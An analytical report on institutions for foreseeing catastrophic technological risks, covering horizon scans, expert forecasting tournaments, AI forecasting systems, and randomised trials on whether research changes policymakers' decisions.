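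In the last stage of Greely's proposal, an umbrella organisation would create several Technology Audit Groups, each following one technology already in use. He suggests subjects such as human genome editing, AI and new energy technologies. An audit would describe how the technology had changed, who was using it, what benefits and risks had appeared, and what should happen next. The industries involved, governments and the public could comment on a draft. Greely expects the audits to cost about five times as much as the scanning, so the whole scheme might cost $30–60 million a year.

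The Collingridge dilemma implies that audits will find many problems only once a technology has become difficult to control. But a technology usually causes smaller problems before a very large one, and an auditor might spot a pattern in them. Audits would also let outsiders check the scanning group's old warnings, including the false alarms. This would be a good reason to run audits and scanning together, though Greely doesn't rely on it.

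Greely thinks the biggest problem with existing horizon scans is that few people hear about them. He therefore emphasises prestige, and would fill the advisory boards with well-known researchers, industrialists and officials. To avoid political control, he prefers a group of national science academies or an international organisation as the sponsor, funded by foundations and charities but not by companies. The scanning groups would have no power to demand information, and no government would have to answer them. Greely calls the plan "a proposal, or perhaps a thought experiment", and accepts that the benefits of early attention are more a hope than something he can demonstrate.

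### International bodies

A national office can do little about a dangerous laboratory in another country. In 2017 a group of Oxford researchers, funded by Finland's foreign ministry, looked for measures that diplomats could take. They scored 107 ideas on difficulty, value and the resources already devoted to them. After further analysis, they kept three, which appear in the Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017): rules for research on cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, international exercises for engineered pandemics, and efforts to draw diplomats' attention to existential risk.

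One proposal for drawing attention to existential risks is a UN Office of Existential Risk Reduction. It would support research, connect researchers with the relevant UN agencies and alert the UN if a new danger appeared suddenly. It could begin as a small team within an existing agency, perhaps the one that works on disaster risk, and become a separate office later. It would need steady funding and probably a member state to champion it.

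The researchers warned that a weak office could make matters worse if other agencies decided that existential risk was no longer their problem. They gave a similar warning about official representatives of future generations, who might also lack the security clearance to follow what a government was doing. They found little evidence on whether such representatives work, and thought it would be hard to collect because few countries had tried them and those countries were unusual.

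The proposal for pandemic exercises has a specific precedent. According to the Global Priorities Project, a simulated smallpox outbreak exposed poor preparation in the United States, which partly led the government to buy enough vaccine for every American in 2002. The anthrax letters of 2001 had also made biological attacks a much more urgent issue, so it is hard to say how much the exercise contributed. Still, unlike a written warning, an exercise lets officials practice the decisions they would face in a real outbreak.

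The IPCC has been the most popular model for AI. Canada and France announced an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, which developed into the Global Partnership on AI, a forum for governments and experts. In 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, called for an independent panel of experts to tell governments what AI systems could do and what was likely to come next. Like the IPCC, the panel would have no regulatory role.

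Critics doubt that the IPCC's methods suit AI. Its full assessments take five to seven years, and governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Their approval makes it hard for them to disown the findings later, but a report on AI produced this slowly would be out of date long before it appeared. The IPCC also relies mainly on published research, which leaves out much of the evidence on AI.

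*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) recommended that the UN lead a broad assessment with wide participation by governments, while a separate, more independent group of scientists studies the risks of advanced AI in greater depth. This sensibly addresses the trade-off between legitimacy and speed, although governments could then choose which report to quote. Both kinds of assessment now exist, one by the UN's scientific panel and the other in the *International AI Safety Report*.

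### An assessment required by law

The United States has gone further than most countries by legally requiring an assessment of existential risk. Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022 as part of a defence bill. It requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA, the federal disaster agency, to coordinate an assessment of the catastrophic and existential risks of the next 30 years. The first report to Congress was due within a year, and the Act requires a new one every ten years.

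RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, carried out the study. It published the *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* in October 2024, about ten months after the deadline for the report to Congress. The assessment covered asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, severe pandemics, nuclear war, rapid climate change and AI. It concluded that the overall risk had grown in recent years and would probably keep growing over the next decade, because of the hazards that depend on human activity.

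After the assessment, the Act also requires the department to supplement federal emergency plans with a strategy for protecting civilians in a catastrophe, test the strategy in an exercise and then make recommendations to Congress. Few other proposals tie an assessment to a fixed series of steps. But these steps are mostly meant to keep people alive after a catastrophe has begun, which would be more useful after a volcanic eruption than after a loss of control over AI. The ten-year interval also suits volcanoes much better than AI.

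### The designs compared

The table compares the designs on four points. "None specified" means that the proposal leaves the matter open.

| Design | Independence | Access to secret or company information | Duty on government to respond | Power to trigger action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research institutes (John and MacAskill) | High: separate from existing offices, with their own agenda | None specified | Optional: the legislature could have to read and answer reports | None |
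| Posterity impact statements (John and MacAskill) | Low: a bill's supporters produce them | Whatever the supporters have | None, apart from public criticism | Possible insurance charge |
| Futures assembly (John and MacAskill) | High: random selection and its own agenda | Can call on experts | None, apart from public pressure | None |
| Upper house (John and MacAskill) | High: random selection | None specified | Laws need its consent | Can block any law |
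| Scanning and audit groups (Greely) | High: long funding and no company money | None specified | None | None |
| UN office (Global Priorities Project) | Depends on funding and member states | None specified | None | Can alert UN agencies |
| Office for Preparedness and Resilience (House of Lords) | Fairly high: at arm's length from ministers | Audits departments; a parliamentary committee sees the classified assessment | Ministers sign off reports for a yearly debate | Sets standards and informs a spending target |
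| AI panel on the IPCC model | Mixed: scientists write, governments approve the summary | Mostly published research | None | None |
| US Act of 2022 | Low: government departments are in charge | Government information | Report goes to Congress | Requires a strategy, an exercise and recommendations |

The most serious gap in these designs is that none clearly gives a body the power to demand a company's documents, though the House of Lords proposal does deal with government secrets. A foresight institution that covers AI would need to know about dangerous test results before a company chose to publish them, and one that covers biotechnology might need DNA suppliers' records of suspicious orders. A legislature could give the body a legal right to such documents and set penalties for leaking them.

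An institution's independence often conflicts with its access to secrets, because governments share secrets more readily with their own staff, who have more reason to avoid embarrassing ministers. The House of Lords committee partly avoided this problem by proposing that the office do the auditing and that members of Parliament, who don't work for ministers, read the classified assessment. An institution could also arrange security clearance for a few outside experts and let them publish their conclusions without the secret details.

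How much power a foresight body should have depends on how often its warnings are wrong. Most issues that a first scan flags will probably be false alarms, so a body that could halt research at that stage would usually do so for no good reason. Requiring a minister to reply with reasons within three months would be a small burden by comparison, so it would be worthwhile even for uncertain warnings. A temporary pause could require a second review by different experts, and a permanent measure could require a vote in the legislature.

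Governments have so far mostly adopted the parts of these proposals that produce information. Britain accepted the yearly debate and the subcommittee but deferred the independent office. The United States commissioned its assessment, and the UN created its AI panel. Lord Bird introduced a bill in the House of Lords that would have made British public bodies assess effects at least 25 years ahead, but it didn't become law. No country has created an upper house for future generations, and the UN has no office of existential risk.

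## How well experts foresee technological dangers

All of these bodies would depend on somebody noticing a danger early. A direct way to test whether experts can do this is to take a complete list of old warnings and check what happened to each, but few researchers have done so. The European Environment Agency chose the cases in *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* because the hazards turned out to be serious, and Hansen and Tickner chose theirs because critics had called them false alarms. Neither collection therefore shows what share of warnings prove right, or what share of dangers somebody warned about. A horizon scan is easier to test, because the participants publish a fixed list before anyone knows the outcome.

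### How a horizon scan works

In the annual conservation scan, which began in 2009, experts submit issues, score them anonymously, debate a shortlist and score it again. Researchers have since used nearly the same method for bioengineering. *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026* (Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues) reports that 26 participants consulted about 700 people between them and submitted 96 issues that might affect conservation in the next 5–10 years. The organisers dropped six out-of-scope issues and merged duplicates, which left 88.

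Each participant then scored all 88 issues from 1 to 1,000 for novelty and potential impact. The organisers sent out the list in three orders so that tired scorers wouldn't always reach the same issues last. They removed issues that more than 55% of participants had already heard of, but participants could ask to keep one that seemed important enough. Thirty-five issues went to the workshop, and the 15 with the best median ranks after a second round of scoring made the final list.

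Some people give high scores to everything, so organisers have to adjust for this before they combine the results. The conservation group converts each person's scores to ranks. *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* (Wintle, Boehm and colleagues, 2017) instead used z-scores in the first round, subtracting each person's average from their scores and dividing the results by the standard deviation of that person's scores. If one participant's scores average 600 with a standard deviation of 100, and another's average 300 with a standard deviation of 50, a 700 from the first and a 350 from the second both become +1 and count equally.

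The method is very cheap. The Applied Ecologist's Blog's *Conservation issues on the horizon* (2019) puts the scan's annual budget at £9,000, hundreds of times less than Greely's proposed scanning group would cost. That can't cover the full value of some 25 experts' time, but a government could still afford many such scans.

Scoring for novelty deliberately removes well-known dangers, which is a drawback for anyone worried about existential risk. Engineered pandemics would probably fail the 55% test in a scan of biotechnology, however dangerous they became. A foresight institution would therefore need to watch known dangers separately. Australia's International Biosecurity Intelligence System does this for animal and plant diseases, using software to collect news and research that registered users then filter. Wintle and colleagues describe how it picked up a report of oyster herpes virus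 at a British farm, which had bought used equipment from an infected farm in France. Further searching showed that businesses closed by the disease were selling their equipment abroad, and Australia began decontaminating all used aquaculture equipment on arrival.

### What became of the issues they chose

The best look-back study, *Ten Years On* (Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues, 2019), reviewed what had happened to each of the 15 issues from the first conservation scan. It also counted each issue's mentions in journals and the news, and scored its change in importance using a similar anonymous method. Five issues had grown greatly in importance, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat. Six had developed moderately, one had had little effect, and three hadn't emerged.

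Many of these issues were obscure when the scan took place. In a 2010 survey of conservation organisations, about three-quarters hadn't heard of microplastics and about half hadn't heard of synthetic meat. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* (Kemp, Adam and colleagues, 2020) credits the conservation scans with identifying both about six years before they caught the public's attention. That is enough time for a government to commission research and pass a law.

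The hit rate was a third counting only the five big successes, or 73% counting the moderate ones too. Fifteen issues are too few for a precise estimate, since five hits are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 62%. Sutherland and his co-authors were also assessing their own work. Several of the successes, such as using mobile phones to collect environmental data, were opportunities rather than dangers.

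A bigger problem is that the figures include no comparison with the issues the group rejected in 2009. If those had developed just as often, the scoring and debate would have added nothing. Reviewing the rejected issues in the same way would test this. The figures also don't show how many important developments nobody submitted. These missed issues matter most for existential risk, since a single miss could be fatal, and Wintle and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to study them.

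A warning can also look mistaken because governments acted to prevent the harm. In 2016 the conservation group warned that melting ice could open the central Arctic Ocean to unregulated fishing. An international agreement that took effect in 2021 prevents such fishing for at least 16 years. Someone who counted only harms that occurred would mark the warning as wrong. Sutherland and colleagues say they can't determine whether listing an issue affects what happens to it.

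The 2016 list also included artificial superintelligence, and the group now points to rapid development in that area. But its look-back on this issue is mostly about AI that identifies species or analyses recordings, and the risk that such tools will divert money from local conservation work. Naming an important technology early is useful, but it is much easier than foreseeing how that technology might cause a catastrophe. The look-back covers only six of the 2016 issues, so it can't be used to calculate a second hit rate.

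In the 2026 scan, the group listed "mirror" biomolecules, which are mirror images of the molecules found in living things. Scientists might one day use them to build mirror bacteria that could evade the immune systems of people and animals. Other scientists had made urgent calls to prevent this before the scan, but the scan may have brought the danger to the attention of conservationists.

The bioengineering scans are closer to the dangers that concern existential risk researchers. In the 2017 scan, 27 people from Britain and the United States cut 70 issues to 34 and then to 20. In the 2020 scan, 38 people from 13 countries cut 83 issues to 41 and then to 20. The final lists were very different, which Kemp and colleagues attribute to the wider range of participants, better methods, a broader definition of the subject and changes in the research itself. If the choice of participants explains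 much of the difference, another equally qualified group might have produced a third list. In the conservation scans, however, Sutherland and his co-authors found little evidence that participants' expertise affected which topics they chose.

Nobody appears to have scored either bioengineering list systematically. Kemp and colleagues mention developments in four of the 2017 issues, including the birth of two girls whose genomes a researcher had edited, and the use of existing vaccine technology against Covid-19. These are successes, but a fair test would include the other 16 issues. The 2020 group made later scoring easier by sorting its issues by when they were likely to become relevant. For five of them, that was in less than five years, a period that has now passed. These included designing proteins for a chosen function, which the group warned could help people make more lethal agents,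 and "cloud laboratories", which run experiments for customers and may not ask what they are for.

Scoring would still be difficult, because many entries describe broad trends. The organisers of the 2017 scan tried to prevent this by showing participants one topic at five levels of detail. They considered research that could be used for harm as well as good too broad a topic, and a single conference about it too narrow. They wanted topics in between, such as changes in the rules on experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Even at that level, people can disagree about whether an issue has "developed".

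### The extinction tournament

Horizon scanners don't usually publish a probability for each issue. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to collect probabilities for the worst outcomes. The 169 participants were either experts on subjects such as AI and biological risks or "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, usually up to two years ahead. From June to October they worked through four stages, making forecasts, explaining their reasons and trying to persuade each other. The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so they also paid bonuses for persuasive reasons and for correctly predicting other participants' forecasts.

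The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, while the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For a lesser catastrophe, the figures were 20% and 9%. The groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war.

Months of discussion barely changed participants' minds. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find this puzzling if participants were weighing the evidence methodically, but less so if they were looking for support for what they already believed. To support the second explanation, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, when events could soon prove them wrong. The same people overestimated how worried the others were.

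Some participants gave more ordinary explanations in comments on the announcement. They had argued through written posts, many hasty, and one recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply. Live conversation might have worked better. But a well-funded tournament with prizes for persuasion couldn't produce agreement, so a foresight institution shouldn't expect its own experts to agree on a single figure for extinction risk. It would do better to publish the range of estimates and explain why the experts disagree.

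The experts behind the 6% figure may also differ a great deal from experts in general. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long taken AI risk seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Just over half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

Wording may matter even more. In a related survey, members of the public estimated extinction risk to be about a million times lower when the question used odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages. One of the institute's employees thought the tournament's participants were less sensitive to this, since most experts already had views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect could make the difference between 6% and a fraction of 1%.

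### How the forecasts turned out

By 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* explains that both groups had expected much slower progress in AI than occurred. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened.

| AI result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
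| Score on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The same trend drove all four results, so the forecasting errors are closer to one mistake than to four. The mistake was still serious, because a government that relied on the superforecasters in 2022 would have thought it had years longer to prepare for these abilities than it really had.

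The experts did better on AI, but this may be because they tended to expect faster technological change in general. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts more so. For example, the experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Across all the questions the institute had scored, the two groups were about equally accurate.

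Individual participants easily beat a sample of educated members of the public but did not beat two very simple rules: assume that nothing will change, or assume that the current trend will continue. The group's median forecast was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was only weak evidence that it beat assuming no change, and none that it beat assuming the trend would continue.

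The simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. A forecaster who always predicts little change will usually score well but miss every unprecedented disaster. A foresight institution that judged its staff only by their average accuracy would encourage them to forecast this way.

The Forecasting Research Institute has since started other projects that could provide more evidence. In July 2025 it published forecasts of biosecurity risks from large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In November it introduced the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which collects experts' predictions of AI progress over time. Repeated forecasts are especially useful in a field that changes this quickly, because researchers can see whether experts correct themselves after a surprise and can score early answers without waiting decades. These projects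 are too new to have much of a record, and the next large group of tournament questions won't have answers until 2030.

### Forecasting by machine

AI systems have recently become about as good as skilled people at answering short-range forecasting questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals were ahead by 0.26 points per question, down from about 20 points a year earlier. The remaining gap could easily be luck, since a gap at least this big would appear about 93% of the time if the two teams were equally good. People still took the top four places when Wilson ranked individual forecasters and AI systems together.

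Other comparisons have found similar results. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters. However, the institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to extrapolate from them. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that in September, for the first time, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines.

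The most obvious benefit of AI for horizon scanning is how much it can read. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, estimates that an AI system can do in half an hour research that would take a person a week. One such system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a single question. In a conservation scan, only two or three people investigate each shortlisted issue, and nobody has time to investigate the rest. AI systems could examine every candidate, including those that people now reject after reading a short summary, and recheck them all each month.

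AI forecasting systems might also let researchers test scanning methods without waiting ten years. Developers already test their systems by giving them old information and checking how well they predict events that have since happened. A researcher could do the same with documents from 2009 and see whether a system picks out microplastics. Text written later may contain the answer, so the test would need a model trained only on older material.

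But answering a question is a different skill from thinking of one. Metaculus, which runs the comparison Wilson reported, cites the number of vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026 as a typical question. Somebody had already decided that this was worth asking, whereas a horizon scanner has to come up with the subject. Very little evidence exists on whether AI can do that well. Participants in the 2026 conservation scan used AI to prepare two of the submissions discussed at the workshop, and neither made the final 15. About a third of pairs chosen at random from the 35 shortlisted submissions would also both miss the final list, so this result shows almost nothing about how well AI can identify subjects.

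### Why short-range accuracy may not carry over

The tournament's most accurate short-range forecasters disagreed about the risk of extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between accuracy on the 38 short-range questions and beliefs about long-term risks. With so few questions, the analysis could have missed a weak relationship, but so far a good short-range record gives policymakers little guidance on whose estimate of extinction risk to believe.

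One reason is distance in time. In research that the Hindustan Times describes, superforecasters predicted events 300 days away about as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days away. But a forecast for 2100 has to cover decades, over which small errors can accumulate, and it depends on inventions, wars and governments that nobody can yet describe.

Good forecasters also rely on how often similar things have happened before. They can do this for elections or company sales, but not for human extinction, which has never happened. They have to choose a comparison, such as earlier technologies that people feared or species that met a more capable competitor, and their estimate depends largely on which one they choose. General outlook may matter too. In the tournament, people who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks,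 even though the technical evidence on the three is quite different. This can be reasonable, for example if they believe that governments handle all crises badly. But it suggests that much of the disagreement isn't about the details of any one technology, so more technical knowledge may not resolve it.

Forecasters also improve by finding out when they were wrong, and extinction forecasts provide almost no such feedback. Someone might start out thinking that the experts' 6% estimate of extinction by 2100 and the superforecasters' 1% are equally likely to be right. If humanity survives to 2100, the probability that the superforecasters were right rises only from 50% to 0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.94), or 51.3%. If there were 100 separate civilisations to observe, the experts would expect about six extinctions and the superforecasters about one, and the results would probably show who was closer.

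A foresight institution can get more feedback by forecasting smaller events that would have to precede a catastrophe or would make one more likely. It might predict how many laboratory infections will occur next year, or when an AI system will first pass a particular test of biological knowledge, and publish its score. The score would help show whether its staff understand the technologies they follow. It would be weaker evidence of how well they foresee catastrophes, which may have different causes from common accidents. For example, a laboratory could reduce minor infections by improving its gloves and still be unprepared for somebody who wants to release a virus.

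## Experiments on whether evidence changes policymakers' decisions

An accurate warning reduces risk only if somebody acts on it. Researchers can test whether officials act on evidence more directly than they can test forecasts of a catastrophe, because they can run experiments on officials doing their ordinary jobs. They give a briefing or report to randomly chosen officials and withhold it from the rest. Random selection matters because officials who ask for research probably differ from those who don't. If both groups are large, they will be similar on average in party, ability and interest, so any later difference between them is probably due to the briefing or report.

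Most of these trials concern everyday subjects such as tax collection and child policy, and many measure outcomes that fall well short of a decision.

### Emails about AI

One trial did deal with AI. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 offices of US state legislators in late 2021. Each office received one of six versions at random. Each version told a story, gave expert information or simply described the think tank, and emphasised either international competition or ethics. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. Every email invited the office to a webinar.

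The researchers measured engagement by counting link clicks, webinar registrations and webinar attendance. Compared with the plain description, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%, too small a gap to show that stories work better. Emails about ethics attracted as much interest as emails about competition. The emails had less effect on legislatures with fewer staff and less money, which probably needed the help most.

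These are relative increases, so their practical size depends on how many offices responded to the plain email. If 5% did (an invented figure), a 28% increase would raise the share to 6.4%, or 14 more offices per thousand. A click also shows very little, since an aide might click out of curiosity and close the page, or click because the email seemed wrong. And if stories attract as much attention as expert information, they can also draw attention to a false alarm, or to the case made by a company that wants to avoid regulation.

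The trial took place about a year before the release of ChatGPT, when few legislators had heard much about AI. They now receive far more material on the subject, so an email from a think tank may not stand out. The finding that ethical arguments worked equally well for both parties may also be out of date. *How new issues become polarized* uses a survey of 129 state legislators to examine whether the early agreement between the parties on AI will last. Email is only one way to reach politicians, and Schiff (2024) looks at another, the influence of public discussion, in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*.

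### Research in posts and bills

*SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement* (Scott, Collier and colleagues, 2023) tested whether research summaries changed what legislators said in public during the Covid-19 pandemic. The researchers randomly chose three-quarters of about 4,050 state legislators on health committees to receive the summaries. Over about a year, these legislators and their staff received up to 75 emails, each linking to a short fact sheet. The emails came from named researchers who would answer questions or meet. The other legislators received nothing.

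The team then searched the legislators' social media posts about Covid-19 for roughly 200 phrases associated with research, such as "evidence-based". Legislators who had received the emails published 24% more posts containing these phrases, with a margin of error from 4% to 48%. That came to an estimated 789 additional posts, or about one for every four legislators over sixteen months. About 70% of the legislators published no such posts.

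Nobody checked whether the posts were accurate, so a legislator who misused a statistic to argue against masks would have counted as using research. The comparison with legislators who got nothing also can't show whether the fact sheets worked better than an ordinary newsletter would have.

In a secondary result, the legislators who received summaries published about 69% fewer posts about creating or sharing new knowledge. (The abstract gives 31%, but the detailed results give a ratio of 0.31, which is a 69% fall.) Scott and colleagues suggest that the emails may have made these legislators think enough research already existed. If so, a foresight institution that sends out confident summaries could weaken demand for research on the dangers that scientists understand least.

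Crowley and colleagues tried a more personal approach with the US Congress in 2019. Their programme, the Research-to-Policy Collaboration, has four steps:

1. A trained member of the team interviews congressional staff about the office's goals and the evidence it needs.
2. The team recruits researchers with relevant expertise and trains them in how Congress works, including the rules on lobbying.
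3. It matches groups of researchers to offices on the basis of the interviews.
4. The researchers and staff meet. After that, the researchers may write fact sheets, testify at hearings or comment on draft bills.

The team randomly assigned 96 congressional offices to either this programme or a much lighter service that offered publicly available research materials. It also assigned 226 researchers to either the programme or a standard training course. All the work was on policy for children and families.

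About six months later, staff in the programme's offices rated the value of conceptual use 7% higher than staff in the other offices. Conceptual use means that research changes how people understand a problem. The two groups' views on instrumental and tactical use didn't differ detectably. Most respondents were legislative assistants and other aides. They knew what service they had received, and some may have given polite answers.

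The team also read the 2,029 bills and resolutions that the 96 offices introduced in six months. Of these, 405 concerned children and families, and 108 of those 405 mentioned research. The trial's manuscript reports that 23.3% more of the programme's offices introduced at least one bill on children and families that mentioned research. But Penn State's *Connecting researchers and legislators can lead to policies that reflect scientific evidence*, a summary from the team's own university, reports that legislators in the programme introduced 23% more such bills. The manuscript's wording fits the statistical method better, because the team modelled the probability that an office would introduce such a bill, rather than the number of bills.

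Even then, the 23.3% could be a relative increase or an increase in percentage points. About 65% of offices overall introduced such a bill. If the two groups were equal in size, a relative increase of 23.3% would mean about six additional offices out of 46, while an increase of 23.3 percentage points would mean about eleven. Either would be a respectable result for a fairly cheap programme. According to *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact*, the programme costs about $1,600 per congressional office, so serving all 535 voting members would cost about $856,000. Greely's proposed scanning group would cost at least $5 million a year.

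The value of the additional bills is less clear. A bill counted if it cited a study or statistics, or if it only called for more research. Staff could have added a citation to a bill whose contents they had already decided, which would be tactical use. Most bills in Congress never become law, and the trial ended too early to show whether these were more likely to.

The programme had a clearer effect on the researchers. Participants learned more about the rules on lobbying and came to see policy work as more useful to their own research. Contact with policymakers fell significantly in the comparison group over the same period. This finding is useful for foresight institutions that rely on outside scientists, because they would have to keep those scientists involved for years.

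Adam Zelizer came closer to measuring decisions in a trial, reported in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (2018), that gave state legislators research on bills before them. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, Zelizer describes working for a caucus, a group of legislators with a shared interest, in an unnamed Southern state. About 75 legislators each received briefings on four of 16 bills, chosen at random, for a total of about 300 briefings, or an average of about 19 per bill. Zelizer could then compare a legislator's positions on bills with and without a briefing.

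Scott and colleagues, apparently describing this trial, report that legislators were 60% more likely to support a bill after a briefing, which is a large effect for a single conversation. But the legislators may have trusted Zelizer because of the caucus, and the bills were already on the agenda, whereas a foresight institution would often have to persuade a legislature to consider a subject at all. It is also a little suspicious that neutral briefings on many different bills raised support overall, since a good briefing should turn legislators against a bad bill. Some of the effect may have come from familiarity rather than the bills' merits.

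### Mayors in Brazil

The strongest evidence that research can change what a government does comes from Brazil, where mayors directly control many local policies. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments run with the national confederation of municipalities, covering 2,150 municipalities in total.

The first experiment tested whether research changed the beliefs of 764 officials, most of them mayors, about programmes for young children. Each official estimated how much such a programme would raise test scores in their own municipality. They could then learn the result of a real study by giving up some of their tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36, so they wanted the information.

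After seeing a result, an official's new belief was roughly a weighted average of the old belief and the study's finding:

new belief = (1 − w) × old belief + w × study's finding

Officials gave the study an average weight, w, of about a third. An official who expected a gain of 10 points and then read about a gain of 4 would typically have revised the estimate to about 8. About a quarter of officials didn't revise their estimates. The researchers found no sign that officials gave more weight to results that confirmed what they already thought.

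Officials gave more weight to larger studies, but far less than the difference in size justified. Under simple assumptions, the ratio w/(1 − w), where w is the weight an official gives a study, should rise in proportion to the number of participants. One study in Colombia had 10.9 times as many participants as one in Jamaica, but officials' ratio was only 1.8 times as high. An official who gave the Jamaican study a weight of 0.3 should therefore have given the Colombian one about 0.82, but the observed pattern implies about 0.44. A comparison of two American studies gave a similar result. The researchers couldn't tell whether officials trusted the large studies too little or the small ones too much.

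It is easy to change a belief for a few minutes on a tablet, so the second experiment tested whether evidence changes policy. The researchers chose tax reminder letters because they are cheap and had worked in several trials. They randomly selected 881 of the 1,818 mayors at a convention and invited them to a 45-minute session on this evidence. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who didn't know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities to ask whether they sent the letters.

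About 32% of municipalities in the comparison group used the letters. Attending the session raised this share by 10.3 percentage points, but only 37.9% of invited mayors attended. Inviting a mayor therefore raised use of the letters by about 4 points (10.3 × 0.379), which is the more useful figure for an institution deciding how many invitations to send. The 10.3-point estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from about zero to 21 points.

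Other results make the effect more believable. Tax officials, who had less reason than mayors to exaggerate, gave nearly the same answers. The session had no effect on an unrelated policy, the use of online purchasing systems. Mayors who couldn't run again were about as likely to adopt the letters as those who could, so re-election doesn't seem to have been the main motive. The trial was too small, however, to rule out a moderate difference between the two groups.

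But the session may have worked mainly by drawing the mayors' attention to the letters. Hjort and colleagues accept that a recommendation without evidence, from people the mayors trusted, might have worked just as well.

### What American cities did with their own results

The mayors in Brazil learned about studies from elsewhere. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) examined whether officials are much more responsive to evidence from their own city, on a policy they helped to design. It followed up 73 trials that 30 American cities had run with the Behavioural Insights Team, an organisation that advises governments on changing people's behaviour. The trials tested small changes to letters, emails and texts, such as simpler wording in a demand for an unpaid fine. City staff had helped to write the new versions, and legal and political objections had already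 been dealt with, so the changes should have been very easy to adopt.

Even so, the cities went on to use the new version in only 20 of the 73 cases, or 27%. How well it had worked made surprisingly little difference:

| Result of the city's trial | Share adopted |
|---|---|
| New version did worse | 25% |
| Did better, but not by a statistically significant amount | 25% |
| Did significantly better | 30% |

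Adoption rose with the size of the effect, from 17% for the weakest third of trials to 38% for the strongest third, but a difference that large could be due to chance. The best predictor of adoption was whether the city had been sending some version of the message before the trial. Cities adopted the change 67% of the time (14 of 21) if they had, compared with 12% (6 of 52) if the message was new. Academics and other forecasters had expected a gap of only 11 percentage points.

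DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this mainly to inertia. When a city already sends a letter, someone has the job of sending it, and changing the words takes little work. A new letter needs a budget, a person and a place in the routine, and once the trial ends nobody has to provide them. When cities dropped a new message, they usually sent nothing at all. The cities got only about a third of the improvement they would have had by adopting every version that worked.

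The researchers did not randomly assign which messages would be new, so this comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment. Departments that already sent letters might have been better run or cared more about the problem. The researchers found the same gap when they compared departments within the same city, which makes the first explanation less likely. They also reanalysed the Brazilian data and found that the evidence had a larger effect on municipalities that already sent taxpayers some kind of message.

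When the researchers asked city employees what would help them adopt successful changes, the employees put priority from their leaders near the top and stronger evidence near the bottom.

### Teaching officials to use evidence

If officials pay too little attention to the quality of evidence, training them might help. Mehmood, Chen and Naseer tested this with deputy ministers at a training academy in Pakistan (*Training Policymakers in Econometrics*, 2023). They randomly gave the trainees either an introduction to measuring cause and effect or a self-help book, along with written assignments (World Bank, *What happens when you train senior civil servants in econometrics?*).

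Those who studied cause and effect rated quantitative evidence 50% more important than the others did. The amount they said they would pay for evidence from randomised trials rose by 300%, while the amount for correlational evidence fell by half. They also became about twice as likely to recommend funding for policies that randomised trials supported.

This is good news for most policies, but it could do harm when the policy concerns existential risks, because no one can run a randomised trial of whether a rule prevents human extinction. The case for such a rule has to rest on theory, comparisons with other technologies and smaller accidents. Officials who have learned to discount everything except trials may dismiss sound warnings along with bad ones. Their training would therefore need to cover how to act when good data won't arrive in time.

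### What clicks and bill wording leave out

Most of these trials measured an early step towards a decision. The table shows how much would still have to happen before anyone benefited.

| Trial | What the researchers measured | What would still have to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Schiff and Schiff | Clicks and webinar sign-ups | Legislators are persuaded, pass a law, and the law works |
| Scott and colleagues | Research terms in social media posts | The posts are accurate and lead to a policy that works |
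| Crowley and colleagues | Staff attitudes and research terms in bills | The research improves the bill, the bill passes, and the law works |
| Zelizer | Support for bills | The bill passes and the law works |
| Mehmood and colleagues | Attitudes and funding recommendations | The government provides the money and the policy works |
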